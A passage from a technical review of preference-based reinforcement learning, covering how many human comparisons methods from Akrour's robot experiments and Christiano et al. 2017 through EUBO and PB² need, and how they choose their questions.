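Wirth then used the preferences to learn weights for the chess program. A smooth noise model produced a stronger player than the ranking loss that Akrour and colleagues had used in 2011 and 2012, though neither matched the hand-tuned version. When Wirth removed the preferences that disagreed with the original evaluation, both methods recovered that evaluation, even from a random tenth of the data. Wirth concluded that noise was the most serious problem in learning from people.

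Wirth and colleagues didn't rank the methods by number of answers in their 2017 survey. They complained that most publications in the field don't spell out the assumptions their algorithms need. A count of two or 15 answers is hard to interpret without knowing those assumptions, because it depends on the features, transition data and simulator used.

### What the evaluator's time is worth

The counts are more impressive if the evaluator's time is the scarce resource, as it was for Akrour and colleagues. A robot can drive, or a simulator can run thousands of rides, while the evaluator does something else. It can be worth doing 2,600 unattended runs to save 100 demonstrations, and more so as computers and robots get cheaper. Wirth notes that researchers usually treat human working time as more expensive than computation.

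The number of answers also didn't grow with the size of the controller. Akrour and colleagues needed about 15 both for a network with 37 parameters and for one with 397. The bicycle controller, which had 210 weights, also took 15. The tasks had little in common, and the learners used different solvers and models of the evaluator. Lucky choices of features alone are unlikely to explain why the counts stayed this low across drug doses, mazes and bicycles.

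Other methods reached similar numbers. Wilson and colleagues needed about 20 queries for the bicycle, although they learned in the space of policy parameters, and Wirth's learner needed about five without a simulator for planning. So a few dozen answers seem to be enough for small control problems with a consistent evaluator. There is much less evidence that they are enough when a person judges a robot with hundreds of sensorimotor states, the situation the method was meant for.

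The number of answers doesn't fully measure even the evaluator's time, because she may have to wait between them. Wirth's learner took between one and 30 minutes to prepare each question. Akrour and colleagues' 2014 program was so much faster that a person could easily finish 15 comparisons with it before Wirth's learner had presented five.

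## 2017 to 2026: the same loop with neural reward models

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied this loop to much larger problems. They wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour and colleagues' papers from 2012 and 2014.

The continuous tasks of 2012 and 2014 had at most four state variables, and the learned score was a weighted sum of features. Christiano and colleagues trained Atari-playing programs and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network $\hat r(o,a)$, which assigns a reward to each observation and action, so nobody had to choose features.

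### Hundreds of short clips

The evaluator no longer watches whole runs. She sees two clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. The program models her answer as

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = 0.9\cdot\frac{\exp\sum \hat r_1}{\exp\sum \hat r_1+\exp\sum \hat r_2} + 0.05,$$

where each sum adds up the predicted rewards over a clip. This is the Luce-Shepard rule with a 10% chance that she answers at random.

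Allowing for random answers fixes a weakness of the 2013 noise model, in which one mistake above the noise bound $M$ permanently ruled out the evaluator's true weights. Now even the most obvious comparison has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, so one mistake can lower the true reward's likelihood relative to a rival's by at most a factor of 19, and later answers can make up for it.

Short clips also make it easier to work out which part of a long run the evaluator disliked. Christiano and colleagues found that the program learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. Evaluators needed a moment to understand any clip, and beyond that their rating time grew roughly in proportion to its length. The team chose the shortest clips for which rating time grew this way.

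Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but needed less than ten times as much human time. The first figure is easy to check because they used 700 answers for each robot task and the 2014 experiments used 2 to 30. The second is rougher because most of the earlier evaluators were programs. Christiano's evaluators took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 answers took 35 to 58 minutes.

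With 700 answers, the learner nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on the eight robot tasks. Answers from people were half as efficient as error-free simulated ones at worst and equally efficient at best, except on one task where they did better. But each result with people comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the tasks. The seven Atari games took 5,500 answers each, with mixed results. On Q*bert, the program trained on people's answers never got past the first level.

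The most convincing result was a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot, which took 900 answers and less than an hour. The researchers had no reward function for a backflip and gave the answers themselves. Akrour and colleagues had wanted to teach robots this kind of behavior in 2011, one that someone can recognize but can't specify.

Christiano and colleagues also estimated that one Atari experiment cost about \$25 for computing and \$36 for human labor at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. That makes sense if contractors can share the work, but Akrour objected in 2024 that spreading the questions over several people defeats the purpose of personalization, which is for the robot to learn what one particular person wants.

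### Why the search for the best question stopped

Christiano and colleagues wrote that a program should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information, citing APRIL, but left this to future work. With neural networks, maximizing the expected utility of selection (EUS) over policies runs into several problems:

1. According to Akrour, solving one problem with deep reinforcement learning can take hours or days. At five hours each, the 100 or so problems that the 2014 program solved before each question would take three weeks.
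2. The results also vary from one training run to the next, and performance sometimes collapses. The proof that EUS can't fall during the search requires each new policy to score at least as well as the previous one.
3. For the bicycle's 20 or so weights, a program can represent all the rewards the evaluator might have in mind with thousands of samples. The reward network in *PB²* has 131,072 connections between its hidden layers alone.

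The usual substitute for thousands of samples is an ensemble, a few networks trained separately on the same answers. Christiano and colleagues used three. The 2014 search could in principle run on an ensemble, because a policy's return under the average of several rewards is the average of its returns under each. But with three networks, there are only seven possible groups that might score a new policy higher than the one it is compared with. If all three score the same policy higher, EUS is the higher of the two predicted scores, and the search looks for the policy with the highest predicted score.

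Christiano and colleagues therefore took their questions from the agent's stored runs instead of searching for policies to ask about. The agent trains continuously on the average of the rewards predicted by three networks. To choose questions, the program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show and keeps the pairs on which the networks' predictions vary most. The team called this a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

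### What each rule tries to learn

Disagreement between reward models can lead to useless questions. Suppose a robot is learning to walk and four reward models are equally likely, one for each combination of whether the evaluator likes a fast gait and whether she minds falling forward or backward more.

| Run | Likes fast, minds forward falls more | Likes fast, minds backward falls more | Dislikes fast, minds forward falls more | Dislikes fast, minds backward falls more |
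|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady walk | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast gait | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Falls forward | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Falls backward | 0 | −8 | 0 | −8 |

The four models' predictions differ most on the two falls, because each model makes a near-certain prediction and two predict the opposite of the other two. But the program will recommend the fast gait whichever fall the evaluator prefers, with an expected score of 5.5. If she compares the fast gait with the steady walk instead, the program can recommend the one she prefers, and the expected score rises to 7.

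| Rule | Pair shown | EUS of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | the two falls | 0 |
| Recent runs of the current policy | two runs with the fast gait | about 5.5 |
| Posterior sampling | half the time the fast gait and the steady walk, otherwise one gait twice | 6.1 on average |
| EUS | the fast gait and the steady walk | 7 |

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that, in a simple navigation task, choosing clips by disagreement often selected ones from places the current policy rarely visited. The answers made the reward model more accurate overall but did little to improve the policy.

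QPA draws clips at random from the ten most recent runs and uses a single reward network. Given the same number of answers, it learned better than PEBBLE and SURF, two methods that choose questions based on disagreement, on six locomotion and three manipulation tasks. QPA also changes how the policy learns from stored data, so not all of the gain comes from how it chooses questions. But QPA did worse when even 20% of the questions were drawn from the whole history.

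QPA is designed to learn the reward only in the states the robot currently visits. Its questions vary only because the policy is slightly random. Akrour called this "pure exploitation" and wondered whether people could rank such similar clips. Hu's experiments couldn't show whether they can, because the evaluator was a program that compared exact scores.

Posterior sampling uses the uncertainty to produce different policies. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019), the algorithm twice draws a model of the world and a model of the evaluator's reward, according to their probability. It computes the best policy for each pair of models and shows the evaluator one run of each policy. The 2014 search for a high EUS also began by drawing one set of weights and solving for its best policy, but then it improved on the result.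 Posterior sampling skips that step, so it needs to solve only two reinforcement learning problems per question, or one if it reuses an earlier policy.

The method relies on the two policies becoming better and more alike as the uncertainty shrinks, rather than estimating how useful an answer would be. Novoseller and colleagues proved that the regret, the total reward lost by not always running the best policy, eventually grows more slowly than the number of steps. To their knowledge, this was the first such guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The guarantee assumes a finite number of states and actions, a reward that adds up over the run, and a probability of preferring one run over another that increases linearly with the difference in their rewards.

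In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) proved guarantees on both the regret during training and the quality of the final policy. The guarantees hold for general Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Their method explores by randomization and collects pairs of runs in batches. It then uses optimal experimental design, a statistical technique for choosing the most informative measurements, to select which comparisons to request. Several people can answer a batch in parallel.

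In their experiments, learning from a small number of comparisons was competitive with learning from the true reward. However, the theory assumes a reinforcement learning oracle, a subroutine that reliably solves the learning problem for a given reward. The theory therefore bounds how many answers the learner needs but doesn't remove the main practical obstacle to EUS, which is solving those learning problems.

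### Akrour's assessment in 2024

By 2024 Akrour considered the number of answers these methods needed the main obstacle. Deep methods at the time needed 500 or more. Akrour called this unrealistic and said it was orders of magnitude more than earlier methods that generated their own questions had needed. Most researchers had also tested the deep methods on simulated evaluators, and little was known about how closely these resemble people.

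Part of the gap exists because the early experiments used simpler tasks and, often, hand-chosen features. The gap is also much smaller when measured in human time, because short clips are quick to judge.

Short clips aren't always possible, though. Akrour was working on crop management, where a policy decides when to plant, water and fertilize. A farmer probably can't judge a few days of watering without seeing the harvest, so they would have to look at a whole season to give each answer. Akrour thought 500 such answers would be too many.

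One remedy Akrour suggested was to learn a model of the environment, so that the program could reuse its data and generate better questions. *UBP2* (2026) does this and uses uncertainty to guide exploration. It learns both the reward and the environment without human demonstrations, earlier data or a pretrained model, and is, according to the paper, the first model-based method to do so.

### EUS in preferential Bayesian optimization

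EUS is still used in preferential Bayesian optimization, the field that began with Brochu's image galleries. In this field, a candidate is a short list of settings and a Gaussian process predicts its value directly, so the program can calculate the EUS of a pair without running anything or solving a reinforcement learning problem.

Astudillo and colleagues generalized a criterion called the expected utility of the best option (EUBO) from pairs to sets of $q$ options:

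$$\mathrm{qEUBO}(x_1,\dots,x_q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{f(x_1),\dots,f(x_q)\}\right].$$

This is the EUS of an evaluator who makes no mistakes. Astudillo and colleagues arrived at it through Viappiani and Boutilier's work and don't cite the robot papers. Like Akrour and colleagues in 2013, they ignore possible mistakes when choosing a question. If the first option must be the current favorite, the criterion becomes the one APRIL approximated. Nielsen, Nielsen and Larsen used that version in 2014 to personalize hearing aids.

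The guarantees also match. Astudillo and colleagues assume the Luce-Shepard rule with noise level λ. The expected loss from a mistake on a pair whose utilities differ by $z$ is $z/(1+e^{z/\lambda})$, which is at most about $0.28\lambda$. So even when answers contain mistakes, the value of the chosen question is within $0.28\lambda$ of the best possible value without them.

To compare this with the 2013 bound of $M/19.64$, we can set λ so that both models give the same error rate at a difference of $M/4$. This makes λ about $0.18M$, and both bounds come to $0.051M$. The two noise models give different error rates on very clear comparisons, but those hardly affect the bound.

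Astudillo and colleagues tested the criterion on six problems with four to seven dimensions. When each question compared two options, it beat every alternative on five of the six problems. Choosing a question took 7 to 12 seconds, and showing four options at a time reduced the number of questions needed. Two of the problems used data from real people, about sushi and about which animation looks more like fire, but a simulated evaluator gave the answers. With seven dimensions, the program asked 28 random questions and then 150 chosen ones, far more than a few dozen.

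Others have since adopted the criterion. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) calls it widely used. In *LILO* (2025), people give feedback in ordinary language, a language model turns it into comparisons, and EUBO helps guide the search.

Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, removed the original reason for using EUS, which was that the expected posterior utility (EPU) took too long to compute. They found an exact formula for how a noisy answer changes the expected value of any option $x$. Let $d = f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ be the difference between the two options shown, and choose units in which the noise has variance 1. Then

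$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid x_1 \succ x_2] = \mu(x) + \frac{\phi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[f(x), d]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[d]+1}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[d]+1}}.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the expected value before the answer, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. An option's expected value rises after the answer if its value tends to be high when the winner's lead is large. The formula is exact when the current beliefs are a Gaussian process, but after earlier comparisons they are only approximately one. The program then searches for four options at once: the two to show and the one it would recommend after each possible answer.

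For example, if the only options to recommend are two independent ones, each with mean 0 and variance 1, EUBO gives the pair a value of 0.56, which is correct if the answer is certain to be right. With noise of variance 1, the exact value is 0.46, so EUBO is too high, although Wu and Gardner describe it as a lower bound on the exact value when answers are noisy. Astudillo and colleagues avoid this problem in their guarantee by subtracting $0.28\lambda$.

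In Wu and Gardner's simulations, where 10% or 30% of the comparisons between top options were wrong, the exact criterion beat nearly all the alternatives in the first 100 questions. EUBO did slightly better in a test without noise. Once EUBO had found a promising region, it tended to pick two options very close together near the estimated best, while the exact criterion kept them apart because it models close comparisons as noisy. For a robot, EUS could therefore lead to questions late in training that people find hard to answer, a problem that Akrour and colleagues had left open in 2014.

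Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) brought the approach back to direct policy search in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. They trained linear controllers with 33 parameters for a simulated hopping robot and 102 for a walking one. The best final results came from a method that searches a region around the current best policy and enlarges that region after successes and shrinks it after failures. The 2011 evolution strategy adjusted its mutations in much the same way.

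The method learns the score directly on policy parameters, which had barely worked with neural networks in 2011. Linear controllers may be easier because their output changes smoothly with their parameters. But all the answers were simulated, and the search still took 330 iterations for the hopper and 1,020 for the walker after a warm start with hundreds of random evaluations.

### PB²: different policies for clearer questions

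In *PB²* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026), Driss and colleagues combined QPA's use of recent runs with a small population of policies. They argue that a single policy soon produces clips too similar to teach the program much, and that an ensemble of reward networks doesn't solve this because the networks quickly become alike.

The population has three policies and one shared reward network. One policy, the anchor, maximizes only the learned reward. Each of the other two, the explorers, maximizes

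$$r_\phi(s,a) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[R_i \ge \alpha R_{\text{ref}}]\,\log q_\psi(i\mid s).$$

The last factor comes from a discriminator, a network that predicts which policy reached a given state. With three policies, a blind guess gives $\log(1/3) = -1.10$, while 90% confidence in the correct policy gives −0.11. An explorer therefore gets a larger bonus in states that the other policies rarely visit. It receives this bonus only if its return $R_i$ is at least $\alpha = 0.9$ times the anchor's return $R_{\text{ref}}$, a condition meant to prevent strange but useless behavior.

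Training repeats the following steps:

1. The three policies act, and the program picks pairs of recent clips across policies.
2. The evaluator compares them, and the program updates the reward network.
3. Both explorers become copies of the anchor.
4. For about 5,000 steps, all three train on the new reward alone.
5. The explorers then get their bonus back and move apart.

Akrour's 2011 method gave policies an explicit bonus for being different, which APRIL replaced with an approximation of EUS. In *PB²*, Akrour returned to such a bonus because neural networks represent uncertainty about the evaluator's preferences poorly. The new bonus compares a policy with the other current policies instead of with an archive of old demonstrations.

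The 90% rule has the same flaw as APRIL's percentage guarantee, because learned scores have no natural zero. If the anchor's return is −100, an explorer needs a return of at least −90, so it has to beat the anchor before it can get a bonus for being different.

Driss and colleagues used the following numbers of answers:

| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| 2D Navigation, crossing an open square | 4 to 10 |
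| PointMaze, getting through a maze | 8 to 20 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 |
| Walker, walking | 100 |
| Walker, running | 250 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 |

These are well below the 500 that Akrour had cited two years earlier, except for the quadruped. They are budgets, not the number of answers needed to solve each task. For the two navigation tasks, the paper gives the average return over five training runs (higher is better). RUNE explores where its reward networks disagree, and the last column shows a simple version of posterior sampling in which each policy has its own reward network.

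| Task and answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation, 4 | **−211** | −406 | −324 | −360 | −321 |
| 2D Navigation, 6 | **−141** | −285 | −156 | −205 | −168 |
| 2D Navigation, 8 | **−179** | −235 | −196 | −251 | −214 |
| 2D Navigation, 10 | −127 | **−112** | −165 | −147 | −116 |
| PointMaze, 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | **36** | 30 |
| PointMaze, 12 | **85** | 64 | 81 | 58 | 73 |
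| PointMaze, 16 | **132** | 116 | 91 | 66 | 118 |
| PointMaze, 20 | **146** | 111 | 98 | 90 | 107 |

*PB²* has the best average in six of the eight rows. It comes last in PointMaze with 8 answers, and QPA does better than it in 2D Navigation with 10. The results vary a lot between training runs, and *PB²* does worse with 8 answers than with 6 in 2D Navigation, so small differences mean little.

One PointMaze example shows why a population can help. After the first four answers, both QPA and *PB²* had learned to prefer the upper left of the maze. QPA was still stuck there after 20 answers. In *PB²*, one explorer had found a better route after 12 answers, and the evaluator preferred its clips. By 16 answers, all three policies were heading the right way.

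### Mistakes on similar clips

The simulated evaluator in *PB²* prefers the clip with the higher true return, but answers at random if the returns differ by less than a fraction ε of the larger one. With ε = 0.1, it chooses at random between clips with returns of 46 and 50, but always chooses correctly between 44 and 50. As in the 2013 noise model, it never makes a mistake when the difference in returns is above a threshold.

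When the feedback contained no mistakes, *PB²* and QPA did about equally well on the walking and running tasks. With ε = 0.1, *PB²* reached a return of about 750 on Walker walking, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. This fits the 2013 finding that better questions lead to fewer mistakes.

The diversity bonus seems to be responsible for much of this. Simple posterior sampling, which also had several policies but no bonus, did about as well as QPA on these tasks. On Walker walking, *PB²* did worse when the bonus was removed or too large. In 2D Navigation, though, simple posterior sampling beat QPA with 4, 6 and 8 answers, so separate reward networks may provide some useful variety there.

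*SENIOR* (2025) also tries to avoid close comparisons by selecting clips whose motions are easy to tell apart, and reports promising results on six simulated and four real-world tasks. RIME, published by Cheng and colleagues in 2024, instead deals with mistakes after they happen by learning to detect answers that are probably wrong. It is one of the methods that Driss and colleagues compared with *PB²*.

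Clearer questions help only with mistakes on close comparisons. An evaluator who misunderstands the task, or deliberately gives false answers, will also be wrong about very different clips. The *PB²* experiments don't test this. No person answered any of the questions in them, so the claim that *PB²*'s clips are easier for people to compare is plausible but untested.

Some recent studies include small numbers of human participants. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten users with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. They rated comparing groups of behaviors as more efficient and more useful than comparing pairs, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

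*Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers compare clips of robots. The interface showed each clip's true return as a tiebreaker, which real users wouldn't have. Even so, in one kind of comparison most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, because the higher-return clip looked clumsy or indirect. A simulated evaluator like the one in *PB²* would have chosen the higher-return clip.
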